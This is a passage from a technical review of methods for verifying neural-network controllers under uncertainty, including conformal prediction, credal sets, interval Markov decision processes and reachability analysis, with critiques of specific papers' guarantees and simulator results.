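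The coverage is an average over initial states. Dutta and colleagues apply Markov's inequality again to bound the share of states that are much worse than average. For λ = 20, at most 10% of draws are states from which the score leaves the padded range more than half the time. If the simulator is deterministic, the score from a given state either always leaves the range or never does, and up to 5% of draws could be states from which it always does.

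### Gaps between the theorem and a trained ensemble

The proof raises the upper estimate without changing the lower one. The parameters of an ensemble of three networks may not allow this, because the same network may give the highest prediction for some states and the lowest for others.

The proof also has a gap where it moves from one distribution to a credal set. It needs a limit on the average excess under every distribution, but the minimum of the worst-case loss depends on the distribution with the largest average *squared* excess. For example, a single initial state might have two possible score distributions. Under the first, the score is 1 with probability 0.0005 and otherwise 0. Under the second, it is always 0.021. With β = 0.001, the worst-case loss is smallest when the upper and lower estimates both equal 0.0005. The first distribution then has the larger average squared excess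 (0.00050 compared with 0.00042), so it alone determines the minimum. But if the second distribution is the true one, the score is always 0.0205 above the upper estimate, which is more than the margin of 0.02, so the coverage is zero instead of 95%.

The problem does not arise if engineers know the distribution of the score from each initial state and if the ensemble minimises the loss separately at every state. A deterministic simulator meets the first condition. Small networks may not meet the second, and the same gap can then appear between two distributions of the initial state.

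A more practical problem is that the theorem has no term for the amount of data. It assumes that the ensemble minimises an average over the true distribution, but training uses only a sample. An ensemble that fitted all 4,200 training scores exactly would have zero loss on them, regardless of its predictions elsewhere. The zero-failure bound and the conformal threshold both depend on the number of samples, but the theorem would give the same 95% guarantee after 42 simulations as after 4,200.

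Engineers could fix this with fresh runs. For each run, they would measure how far the score lies outside the ensemble's range, counting the distance as negative if the score is inside, and apply the conformal rule to these distances. The resulting margin would replace λβ and be valid for a finite sample. Robust conformal prediction could add an allowance for distribution shift.

### Ten simulated control tasks

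Dutta and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The smallest, balancing a pole on a cart, has 4 dimensions, and two tasks with a humanoid robot have 47. The controllers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each ensemble had three networks, each with two layers of 50 neurons. The score was the average reward per time step. Only the initial state varied between runs, and everything after it was deterministic.

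To check the guaranteed scores, the researchers drew 20,000 initial states uniformly from the whole permitted region for each of three values of β (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01). For each value, between 99.1% and 100% of the runs scored above the bound, compared with a target of 95%.

A high average reward does not always mean a run was safe. In the standard version of the pole task, the reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls and the run ends, so the average is 1 however soon the pole falls. The guaranteed scores for this task were 0.98 at β = 0.001 and 0.80 at β = 0.01, which are 1 minus the margins of 0.02 and 0.20. A safety claim would need a different score, such as the time until the pole falls.

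Making β smaller reduces the margin but can weaken the bound, because the loss then hardly penalises a wide range. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the guaranteed score fell from 9.1 at β = 0.001 to 3.97 at β = 0.0001.

The researchers also compared the ensemble's padded range with ordinary conformal prediction at a target of 95%. Both methods used the states that active learning had collected, which are concentrated in the boxes around points of high disagreement. The test states were uniform over the whole region, so the test distribution differed from the one used for calibration. These are the results for β = 0.001:

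| Task | Dimensions | Conformal coverage | Conformal width | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (pole on a cart) | 4 | 100% | 0.0012 | 100% | 0.042 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 6 | 94% | 0.0067 | 100% | 0.051 |
| Reacher | 8 | 91% | 0.033 | 100% | 0.085 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 92% | 0.0028 | 100% | 0.050 |
| Hopper | 12 | 97% | 2.9 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 18 | 93% | 0.49 | 100% | 1.9 |
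| Walker | 18 | 94% | 5.2 | 99% | 5.2 |
| Ant | 29 | 94% | 3.2 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 98% | 2.7 | 99% | 2.8 |
| Humanoid standing up | 47 | 95% | 143 | 100% | 262 |

Conformal prediction missed its coverage target on six tasks, by up to four percentage points, while the ensemble always met it. Dutta and colleagues attribute the difference to the shift. However, conformal prediction also fell slightly short on four tasks when the test states came from the same distribution as the training data. Its average coverage over the ten tasks was 94.7% without the shift and 94.8% with it, so the shift hardly affected its average.

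The ensemble's higher coverage often came from much wider intervals. Its interval was 35 times as wide as the conformal one for the inverted pendulum and 18 times as wide for the swimmer. In these two tasks and the double pendulum, most of the ensemble interval's width came from the margin on its two sides, which adds 0.04 regardless of the scale of the rewards. On the hopper, though, the ensemble had higher coverage and a narrower interval.

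Robust conformal prediction reached coverage similar to the ensemble's, often with narrower intervals. In the tests where the ensemble used β = 0.01, robust conformal prediction reached at least 95% coverage on all ten tasks, even with its smallest allowance for a shift. With its largest allowance, it reached at least 99% on every task, while the ensemble reached 98% to 100%. At that setting, the ensemble's intervals were narrower on three tasks (ant, walker and humanoid standing up), equally wide on one and wider on six. For the double pendulum, the intervals were 0.0087 wide for robust conformal prediction and 0.41 for the ensemble. At β = 0.0001, the ensemble's interval for this task was 3.6 wide, about 400 times as wide as the robust one, although the ensemble's margins added only 0.004.

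### Contaminated families

The family of input distributions in the paper is a contaminated family, a standard model in robust statistics:

P = (1 − α)P₀ + αQ.

P₀ is a mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions. Q can be any distribution over the initial states, so a fraction α of runs can start from any of them. Dutta and colleagues allow any α between 0 and 1.

Suppose a run fails with probability p under P₀, where failing means scoring below the guaranteed value. If at least one initial state always fails, the worst Q starts every run there. The upper probability of failure is then

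(1 − α)p + α.

The same formula works for averages. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) includes contamination in a class of models whose lower probabilities determine the exact worst-case average of any bounded continuous score. For a contaminated family, that worst-case average is (1 − α) times the average under P₀ plus α times the lowest possible score.

If p = 0.02 and the limit is 0.05, α can be at most 0.03/0.98, or about 0.03. This is almost the same as the bound for a total variation distance of 0.03. An engineer would have to be confident that at least 97% of runs in use start according to P₀.

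For any α above 0.05, the limit of 0.05 can hold only if no initial state fails. In the tests at β = 0.001, between 0.2% and 0.3% of runs scored below the bound for the half-cheetah, the hopper and the walker. All three tasks therefore have failing states, and the 95% guarantee is false for every family with α above 0.05. An ensemble that exactly minimised the worst-case loss over a more contaminated family would have to predict wider ranges for the guarantee to hold.

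The formula also gives a simpler way to get a guarantee for the whole family. Engineers can fix the bound first, test it on fresh runs drawn from P₀, and then add the contamination. If none of 20,000 fresh runs fails, p is at most 0.00015 with 95% confidence, and the limit of 0.05 allows α to be almost 0.05. This argument does not depend on how well the ensemble was trained, but the ensemble and Sherlock can still help propose a bound that is likely to pass the test.

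### Is the uniform distribution in the family?

Dutta and colleagues state that the family includes the uniform distribution over the whole region, and use this to explain the ensemble's success in the shifted test. But mixing in Q can add probability anywhere and cannot remove any of the (1 − α)P₀ that is already there. The uniform distribution is in the family only if

(1 − α)p₀(x) ≤ u(x) for every x,

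where p₀ and u are the densities of P₀ and the uniform distribution.

This condition is hard to meet when the training data are concentrated in small boxes. Suppose P₀ matches the training data, with 1/21 of its probability spread over the whole region and 1/21 in each of the 20 boxes. Each box was half as wide as the range of initial states, so in 10 dimensions it fills (1/2)¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the region. Inside a box, p₀ is then about 49 times the uniform density, even if no other box overlaps it. The uniform distribution therefore belongs to the family only if α is at least 0.98. In 47 dimensions, α would have to be almost exactly 1, so the family would contain practically every distribution.

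Engineers could instead choose the uniform distribution as P₀. The family would then contain it for every α, but would contain the distribution that produced the training data only if α was at least 0.95. With either choice, a family with an α of 0.03 contains only one of the two distributions used in the tests. The ensemble's coverage on the other is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it.

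The tests also provide little information about the worst members of the family, which put as much weight as possible on failing states. Engineers would have to search directly for low scores to find those states, because uniform sampling can miss a small cluster of them in a 47-dimensional space. The family describes only the initial state. The robot's mass, floor friction, sensor noise and controller delay were the same in every run, and all ten systems were simulations.

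### Networks that predict sets of distributions

An imprecise neural network outputs a range of scores, such as 0.90 to 0.97. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that this range is not a credal set, although they see a similarity. Two related designs do output credal sets.

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) builds on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their parameters. Designers choose a prior distribution over the parameters, and training updates it with the data. They also choose a likelihood, which describes how the data depend on the parameters and includes the network's architecture. Because both choices are partly arbitrary, Caprio and colleagues use several priors and several likelihoods, and train one network for every combination. Six priors and two architectures give twelve networks. For each new input, every network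 predicts a distribution over the outcomes, and the credal set contains these distributions and all their mixtures.

From this set, the method computes the smallest group of outcomes whose lower probability reaches a chosen level. Take three networks that assign these probabilities to five outcomes, of which the last two are combined here:

| Network | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcomes 4 and 5 |
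|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

For a level of 90%, outcomes 1 and 2 would be enough under the first network alone, which assigns them a total probability of 95%, but the other two networks each assign them only 80%. Adding outcome 3 raises the three networks' totals to 98%, 90% and 95%, so the lower probability is 90%. Every mixture of the networks also assigns the three outcomes at least 90%.

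This region has the stated coverage if the true distribution of outcomes lies among the mixtures. The credal set reflects differences among the priors and architectures the designers chose, and if all of them are wrong in the same way, the true distribution can lie outside it. The updated distributions are also too complicated to compute exactly, so the method approximates each with a simpler one. Caprio and colleagues note that all the approximations could in theory coincide, which would hide the uncertainty. They report that the method did better than an ensemble of Bayesian neural networks at predicting vehicle motion and controlling an artificial pancreas.

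*CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024) gets a credal set from a single network by replacing each weight with an interval. Interval arithmetic propagates these intervals through the layers to give a lower and an upper probability for each class. Every ordinary network whose weights lie inside the intervals is guaranteed to predict probabilities within these bounds.

To choose one class, the method picks the distribution that lies at the same relative position in every interval. Suppose the intervals are 0.5 to 0.8 for "car", 0.1 to 0.4 for "lorry" and 0 to 0.2 for "bus". The lower limits add up to 0.6 and the widths to 0.8, so the method goes halfway up each interval to reach a total of 1, which gives 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10.

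Training compares only this single distribution with the correct label. The loss does not reward an interval for containing the true probability, and it has no equivalent of the two terms Dutta and colleagues use to penalise scores outside the range. The interval arithmetic is sound with respect to the weights, but it does not establish how often the output intervals contain the true class probabilities.

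### Does wide disagreement mark unfamiliar inputs?

All three designs are meant to produce wider sets for inputs unlike the training data. Researchers usually test this by training a classifier on one collection of images and mixing its test images with images from another collection. They rank all the images by uncertainty and compute the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

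Wang and colleagues trained credal interval networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used photographs of house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar images. When they ranked images by epistemic uncertainty, the part meant to represent ignorance, a single credal network had an AUROC of 0.727 and an ensemble of five had 0.791. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks had 0.783, and the best ensembles of Bayesian networks had about 0.84. Ranking by total uncertainty, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty, raised the credal ensemble's AUROC to 0.895. Its ability to detect house numbers therefore did not come mainly from epistemic uncertainty.

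Comparisons like this vary both the networks and how they represent uncertainty. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by representing the same networks' predictions both as a distribution that gives each prediction equal weight and as a credal set defined by the lowest and highest predicted probability of each class. They applied three uncertainty measures to each representation, for six types of network and 14 benchmarks, with ten training runs per setting.

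The table gives the average AUROC for detecting house numbers after training on CIFAR-10, and for detecting artificially corrupted photographs after training on pictures of ships:

| Representation | Measure | House numbers | Corrupted ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Mutual information | 0.766 | 0.825 |
| Distribution | Variance of each class probability | 0.769 | 0.830 |
| Distribution | Wasserstein distance from a central prediction | 0.817 | 0.851 |
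| Set | Difference between largest and smallest entropy | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Set | Maximum mean imprecision | 0.804 | 0.846 |
| Set | Generalised Hartley measure | 0.830 | 0.856 |

The best measure for a set slightly outperformed the best one for a distribution, but the choice of measure mattered more than the choice between a set and a distribution. The Wasserstein distance ranked first at rejecting the familiar images that the network was most likely to misclassify, though the differences were tiny. The researchers conclude that neither representation is better in general.

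The entropy difference, which Caprio and colleagues use to measure epistemic uncertainty, did worst on the ships. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the classes, so every credal set that contains both the uniform distribution and a certain prediction of one class has the same entropy difference, whatever other distributions it contains. The generalised Hartley measure captures more of the set's shape, but computing it involves every possible group of classes, which means 1,024 groups for ten classes and over a million for twenty. Chau and colleagues developed maximum mean imprecision, the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes, partly because an upper bound on it is much faster to compute. With two classes, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both reduce to the width of the probability interval, the closest equivalent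 of the disagreement that Sherlock maximises.

An AUROC of 0.83 is still too low for a dependable alarm. If the uncertainty scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow normal distributions with the same spread, an alarm that goes off for 5% of familiar images would catch only about 38% of unfamiliar ones. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) found a similar overlap for a classifier that assigns probabilities to groups of classes. Its credal sets were mostly narrow for familiar photographs, but for unfamiliar ones their width varied from one prediction to the next.

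These experiments used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about ensembles that predict a controller's score. For such ensembles, narrow ranges in unfamiliar regions would do more harm than wide ranges in familiar ones, which would only cause some unnecessary simulations.

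## How is a whole control system verified when its dynamics and sensors are uncertain?

Dutta and colleagues treat a whole simulated run as one function of the initial state, so their bounds apply only to that simulator and controller. To cover a car whose dynamics and sensors differ from the simulator's, engineers have to follow the closed loop one step at a time and allow for uncertainty in each.

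Errors in a control system can accumulate over many steps, so bounding the error of a single network call is not enough to verify the whole system. Suppose errors in the steering command can move a car at most 1 centimetre sideways per step. If the closed loop shrinks any existing deviation by 10% per step, the deviation never exceeds 10 centimetres. If the loop enlarges it by 5% per step, the deviation can reach 13 centimetres after 10 steps and more than 2 metres after 50. The controller's errors also change its later inputs. A car that has drifted to the edge of its lane gets camera images that were rare in testing, and the network's error on those images may exceed the tested bound.

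### Interval Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model with finitely many states and actions, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. An interval Markov decision process specifies only an interval for each of these probabilities. Each pair of a state s and an action a therefore has a credal set K(s, a), which contains every distribution over next states that respects the intervals. To model a physical system this way, engineers divide its continuous state space into regions and treat each region as one state.

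Let V_k(s) be the guaranteed probability of staying safe for k more steps from s. It is always 0 for an unsafe state. For a safe state, V_0(s) = 1 and

V_{k+1}(s) = max over a of min over P in K(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V_k(s′).

The minimum selects the worst distribution in the credal set, and the maximum selects the best action against it. If the controller is already trained, the network determines the action, so there is no maximum.

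In the simplest case, a system has one safe state, stays in it with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97 at each step, and cannot return once it leaves. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.90 after one step, 0.81 after two and 0.35 after ten. Using the maximum instead of the minimum gives an upper bound of 0.74 after ten steps, so the gap between the bounds grows from 7 percentage points after one step to 39 after ten.

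With more states, finding the worst distribution takes a short calculation. Suppose a car's next state can be the lane centre, the lane edge or off the road, with these invented numbers:

| Next state | Interval | Value of that state | Worst distribution | Best distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Edge | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Off the road | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

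The lower limits add up to 0.75. The remaining 0.25 goes to the state with the lowest value until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the next lowest. The guaranteed value is 0.69, and filling the states in the opposite order gives 0.81. This procedure only requires sorting the states by value, so the recursion is practical even for very large models.

The recursion can use a different distribution at every state and step. This covers conditions that change during a run, but it is too pessimistic if the same unknown quantity affects several states. For example, suppose a drone misses one gate if the wind comes from the left and a later gate if it comes from the right. If the wind comes from the left with the same unknown probability q at both gates, independently each time, the drone passes both with probability q(1 − q). For q between 0.2 and 0.8, this is at least 0.16. The recursion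 can use q = 0.8 at the first gate and 0.2 at the second, so it guarantees only 0.04. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, note that treating the state-action pairs separately is necessary to keep the computation tractable.

### Intervals from data

Badings and colleagues consider systems with known linear dynamics and additive noise of unknown distribution, such as a drone in turbulence. Each action aims at the centre of one region, and the controller computes the command that would take the system exactly there without noise. An action is available only in regions where such a command exists for every state. The next state is then the target plus noise, wherever in the region the system started, so grouping states into regions adds no error that could build up over time. For the same reason, an action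 has the same intervals in every region where it is available, so a model with 1,000 regions and 1,000 actions needs at most a million intervals instead of a billion.

To get the intervals, the method adds N recorded noise samples to each target and counts how many land in each region. It then uses the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with random constraints, to turn each count into an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. Dividing the count by N can give a badly wrong estimate when N is small. If the guaranteed probability of success exceeds the requirement, the design is finished. If even the best-case probability falls short, more samples will not help. Otherwise, the method collects more samples and tries again.

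The guarantee holds only if all the intervals are correct at once, which requires much higher confidence in each one. Consider a controller that acts ten times a second, so that it takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes, and suppose none of 10,000 noise samples takes the system out of its safe region. A single interval at 95% confidence then puts the probability of leaving the region at no more than 0.0003 per step, which guarantees a 74% chance of staying in it for 1,000 steps. If 10,000 intervals share the 5% error probability equally, the bound rises to 0.0012 per step and the guaranteed chance drops to 30%.

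The system's next state depends on where in a region it starts, because a trained network does not steer towards the centres of regions. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) handles this variation for systems whose dynamics and noise are both unknown. Its method requires a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how quickly the next state can change with the current state and command. If the constant is 2 and a recorded transition started 5 centimetres from another state in the region, the same command and noise would have taken that other state to within 10 centimetres of the recorded outcome. The method encloses all such outcomes and combines the enclosures with transition counts to get limits that hold throughout the region.

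*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that the enclosures can also create transitions that never occurred in the data, and that the probability intervals for these transitions start at zero. This matters most when the system must eventually reach a target. For example, a robot might either reach its target or stay where it is at each step. If its probability of reaching the target is between 0.01 and 0.3 per step, it will eventually get there with probability 1. If the interval is 0 to 0.3, the guaranteed probability of getting there is zero, however many steps the robot is given.

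The grid limits the number of state variables. Twenty slices along each of four variables make 160,000 regions, and twenty along each of a drone's 12 variables make about 4 × 10¹⁵. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) says this state explosion limits accuracy as well as scale, because engineers have to use a coarse grid when a fine one would take too much computation.

Nazeri and colleagues need fewer intervals because they store the probabilities for each variable separately. With four variables and 20 slices each, one region and action need 80 intervals instead of 160,000. Each interval then gets a larger share of the permitted error probability, which makes it narrower. In tests on five systems, the guaranteed probabilities were up to 25 percentage points higher than with an ordinary interval model, and the method used up to 23 times less memory. It still has to consider every region, and the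 largest system tested had four dimensions. It also assumes that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. A gust that pushes a drone sideways and tilts it at the same time violates this assumption, unless a change of coordinates can separate the two effects.

### Bounded errors in the estimated state

The recursion assumes that the controller receives the true current state. A car with a camera has only an estimate, and modelling how every possible scene becomes an image is much harder than modelling the car. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) avoid modelling the images by assuming that the estimate equals the true state x plus an error e that stays within fixed limits. They then look for the worst sequence of errors.

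Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest failure state, negative inside the failure region. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that the system can reach between time t and the end of the run if the errors and disturbances d are as harmful as possible. If V is positive, the system is safe from x. The value satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + min over d, e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d), l(x) − V } = 0.

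Here f gives the rate of change of the state. The inner minimum finds the error and disturbance that reduce V fastest, and the term l(x) − V ensures that V never exceeds the current distance to failure. A solver starts with V = l at the end of the run and works backwards on a grid. For a simple controller, it can compute the inner minimum exactly. For a neural network, alpha-beta-CROWN bounds the commands that the network could give for any permitted error, and the solver uses the worst command within those bounds.

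Lin and colleagues tested this on an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a formula with two constants converts them into a steering command. The error limits came from test images made in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft was provably safe from its starting position with limits that covered 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, it was no longer safe, but other values of the two constants made it safe again.

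The remaining 0.32% matters because the proof requires every error in a run to stay within the limits. If errors were independent and the aircraft processed ten images per second, 47% of runs would contain at least one error outside the limits. The aircraft may still stay on the runway in those runs, since a single large error may do little harm, but the proof does not cover them.

The other case study is a rover whose position estimate gets worse in the dark until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues assumed that the error limits grow by 10 centimetres per second in each direction. For comparison, they simulated 10,000 runs from each state on the grid, with random errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the worst sequence of errors pushes the rover steadily towards an obstacle.

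Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a verifier that represents the possible states at each step by a simple shape such as a box. The shape includes some states that the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from those as well, so error accumulates. This is known as the wrapping effect. For the same rover network, the set of states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as with the Hamilton–Jacobi method after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. The Hamilton–Jacobi method avoids the wrapping effect by storing values on a grid, but like interval models it scales poorly with dimension, and the case studies had three state variables plus time.

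### Geometric models of images

Engineers do not need to assume error limits if they can describe how the scene changes with the state. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) verify networks that map images directly to commands. They divide the scene into objects, such as a cart and the pole it balances, and specify how each object moves or rotates as the state changes. A small change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so letting each pixel vary independently would also admit a huge number of images that no camera could produce.

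For a given range of states, the method computes linear bounds on the colour and transparency of every pixel of each object. It then layers the objects into a full image and propagates the bounds through the network and the dynamics to enclose the next state. Repeating this gives reachable sets for several steps. On three standard simulated tasks with colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, bounding the images took 4 to 26 seconds. The enclosures became looser with every step. For a swinging two-part arm, they also loosened faster at the highest resolution, possibly because the network trained on those images behaved less predictably.

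The proof is sound for images that follow the geometric model exactly. The model would have to include low sun or dirt on the lens for the proof to cover them, but the experiments included only the movement of objects. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need a further guarantee to cover the differences between simulation and reality.

### Conformal bounds on perception errors

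Conformal prediction can give error limits without a model of the images, if engineers calibrate it on images for which they know the true state. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues cite several controllers that use conformal prediction to allow for sensor errors. Because these methods require exchangeable data, they allow for glare only if it was about as common during calibration as it is in operation.

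A single bound for all states is needlessly loose near the centreline if the network is accurate there but poor near the edge of the runway. Engineers can divide the runway into zones and calibrate each one separately. A bound with 99% coverage then needs at least 99 calibration images per zone. Separate bounds also remain valid if a new controller spends more time near the edge, as long as the distribution of images within each zone stays the same.

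This coverage applies to one image at a time. If the error on each of 200 images in a run may exceed its bound with probability 1%, the per-image bounds guarantee nothing about the whole run. Scoring each calibration run by its largest error relative to the local bound, as Hashemi and colleagues did for their flowpipes, gives a guarantee for the whole run, but it holds only for the controller that produced the calibration runs.

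### Simulation-gap functions

Errors in the dynamics can also vary from state to state. A simple model of a wheeled robot may be accurate at low speed and poor in fast turns, so one error bound for all states would be either too large or too small. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compute a bound that depends on the state x and the command u. For each state variable i,

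|E[f̂_i(x, u, w)] − f_i(x, u)| ≤ γ_i(x, u),

where f is a simple mathematical model, f̂ is a detailed simulator and w is the simulator's random noise.

From each state in a dense sample, the researchers run the model once and the simulator many times, using the same command for one time step, and compare the model's result with the simulator's average. They fit a simple function that lies above all the measured differences. To cover states between the samples, they add the distance to the nearest sample multiplied by a Lipschitz constant. They also add a margin for the error in the average.

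The Lipschitz constant is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the model, the simulator's average and the fitted function. Sangeerth and colleagues say the assumption is not restrictive because engineers can estimate these constants from data. But samples can miss an abrupt change between them, such as a wheel hitting a kerb, which makes the estimate too low.

In the main experiment, a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) simulated in Gazebo had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed with an earlier gap function that ignored randomness collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting state. The controller designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs, so with 95% confidence its collision rate from that state is at most 0.3%.

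The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it bounds only the average next state. If a robot's average path passes 20 centimetres from a wall and its position varies with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, about 16% of runs would be past the wall at that point. When the dynamics are non-linear, the theorem does not fully cover even the average path, because applying the dynamics to the average state generally does not give the average next state.

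The stated guarantee of 95.95% is also doubtful. Its proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time, but the controller needs the bound to hold for all of them at once. As with the intervals above, covering them all would require dividing the error probability among them. The printed parameters also don't reproduce the 95.95%. A variance bound of 0.007, a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 repetitions give an error probability of 0.07 for the first variable, but the paper gives 0.0028. Using the printed values for all three variables would give a guarantee of 57%.

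Despite the paper's title, the method measures the gap between two computer models, on the assumption that the better one is close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to use real-world data in future. Such data will be harder to collect because a physical robot cannot easily start from the same state 1,000 times.

### When the controller changes

Interval models and gap functions bound the uncertainty for each state and command separately, so they stay valid when engineers change the controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a conformal bound on the largest model error in a whole run. This bound is no longer guaranteed to hold once the controller changes, so they update the controller gradually.

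Their rule uses the current safety margin r_old and the conformal threshold q from runs with the current controller. The new margin is the smallest r that satisfies

r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|,

where κ limits how much the largest model error in any run can increase per unit of change in the margin. Suppose r_old = 2 and κ = 0.3. If new data give q = 1.5, the margin falls only to 1.62, because the extra 0.12 covers the effect of changing the controller. If q rises to 2.5, the margin has to increase to 2.71.

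The margin settles near a stable value if κ is below one third and the thresholds are accurate enough. If κ is 1 or more, no margin satisfies the rule when q exceeds r_old. The formula for κ uses Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the model and the controller, and its value grows exponentially with the length of the run. The method therefore suits short runs, or systems for which engineers can estimate a smaller κ from data.

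In one test, a simulated robot crossed a maze with 17 round obstacles. The target was for the margin to exceed the model error in at least 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once did so in 66.8% of runs, and one recalibrated each time without an allowance for the change did so in 87.2%. Only the new rule met the target, at 99.8%. The robot stayed safe in every run under all three methods, so the test does not show that the new rule prevents collisions. One likely reason the robot stayed safe even when the margin was too small is that the safety condition assumes the model error always pushes the robot straight towards the obstacle, which is rarely the case.

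Each update in the maze had a confidence of 95%, which applies to that update alone. The 5% error probabilities can add up, and over 20 updates they sum to 100%. A claim that all 20 controllers meet their targets would therefore need much higher confidence in each.

### Robust guarantees for average cost and for the state distribution

Two other approaches allow for a shift within a Wasserstein distance, but they cover very different systems:

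| | Distributionally robust PAC-Bayes | L1-DRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Known and linear | Non-linear, with unknown parts |
| Controller | Linear, drawn at random from a fitted distribution | A controller for the known part plus an adaptive correction |
| Data needed in advance | Sampled disturbances | None from the true system |
| Wasserstein radius | Chosen by the engineer | Computed from known limits on the system |
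| Guarantee | Limit on the average cost of a run | Limit on the shift in the state distribution at each time |

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average performance of a model drawn at random from a distribution Q that was fitted to data. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, apply it to controllers and add an allowance for shift. With confidence 1 − β, the worst-case average cost over all disturbance distributions within Wasserstein distance ρ is at most

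training cost + ρL + √(2σ²(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/β))/(n − 1)).

L measures how strongly the closed loop can amplify a disturbance, averaged over the controllers in Q. The last term accounts for having only n sampled disturbances. It depends on how much the cost varies, σ², and on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, a distribution chosen before seeing the data. Because L depends on the controllers, favouring those that amplify disturbances less can reduce the penalty for distribution shift.

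Herceg and Antunes tested the bound on a simulated system with two state variables over ten steps. They shifted the average disturbance by an amount within the chosen radius of 0.08, which is nearly as large as a typical disturbance over the whole run (about 0.09). The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low for every sample size, while the robust bound held. The robust controllers also had a lower cost. Because the shift was chosen to lie inside the radius, the test does not show how an engineer would find the right radius for a physical system. The guarantee is also an average over controllers and runs, so if the average cost is at most 0.2 and a cost of 1 means failure, up to 20% of runs could still fail.

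*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) uses adaptive control instead. It divides the system into a known part and an unknown part, which can affect both the average motion and the strength of the noise. During a run, the controller uses the measured state to compensate for the unknown part. The paper shows that this keeps the true distribution of the state within a computable Wasserstein distance of the distribution predicted from the known part. Engineers can therefore plan with the known model and add this distance as a margin. The unknown part need not have a particular form or be bounded, but engineers must know limits on how fast it can grow. The known part must also be stable without noise. The design builds on earlier L1 adaptive controllers, which have flown on a NASA scale-model transport aircraft and a Learjet.

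The margin's usefulness depends on the order of the Wasserstein distance. If the distance of order p is at most w, the true and predicted states can be paired so that they differ by more than r with probability at most (w/r)^p. For w = 2 centimetres and r = 40 centimetres, this is 5% for order 1, but only about 6 in a million for order 4. Gahlawat and colleagues can guarantee higher orders if the system predicted from the known part has them too. The bound applies to each point in time separately, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. The controller also needs to measure the full state, and the guarantee does not allow for error in that measurement, so it does not cover a car that estimates its position from camera images.

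## Do verified controllers stay safe outside the model they were verified in?

Most experiments so far took place in simulators, which share many of the assumptions behind the guarantee. Only a few groups have run verified controllers on physical machines. The failures they found had several causes, and a larger credal set would have covered only some of them.

### A small racing car

In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues verified networks that steer a tenth-scale racing car around the right-angled turns of a corridor. The car drives at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of a fan of laser rays. The network converts these distances into a steering angle ten times a second.

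The proof relies on two models. One predicts the car's motion from its speed, heading and steering angle. The other calculates where each ray would meet a wall, given the car's position and heading. The goal was to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the corridor stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for 7 seconds, which is long enough to take the first turn.

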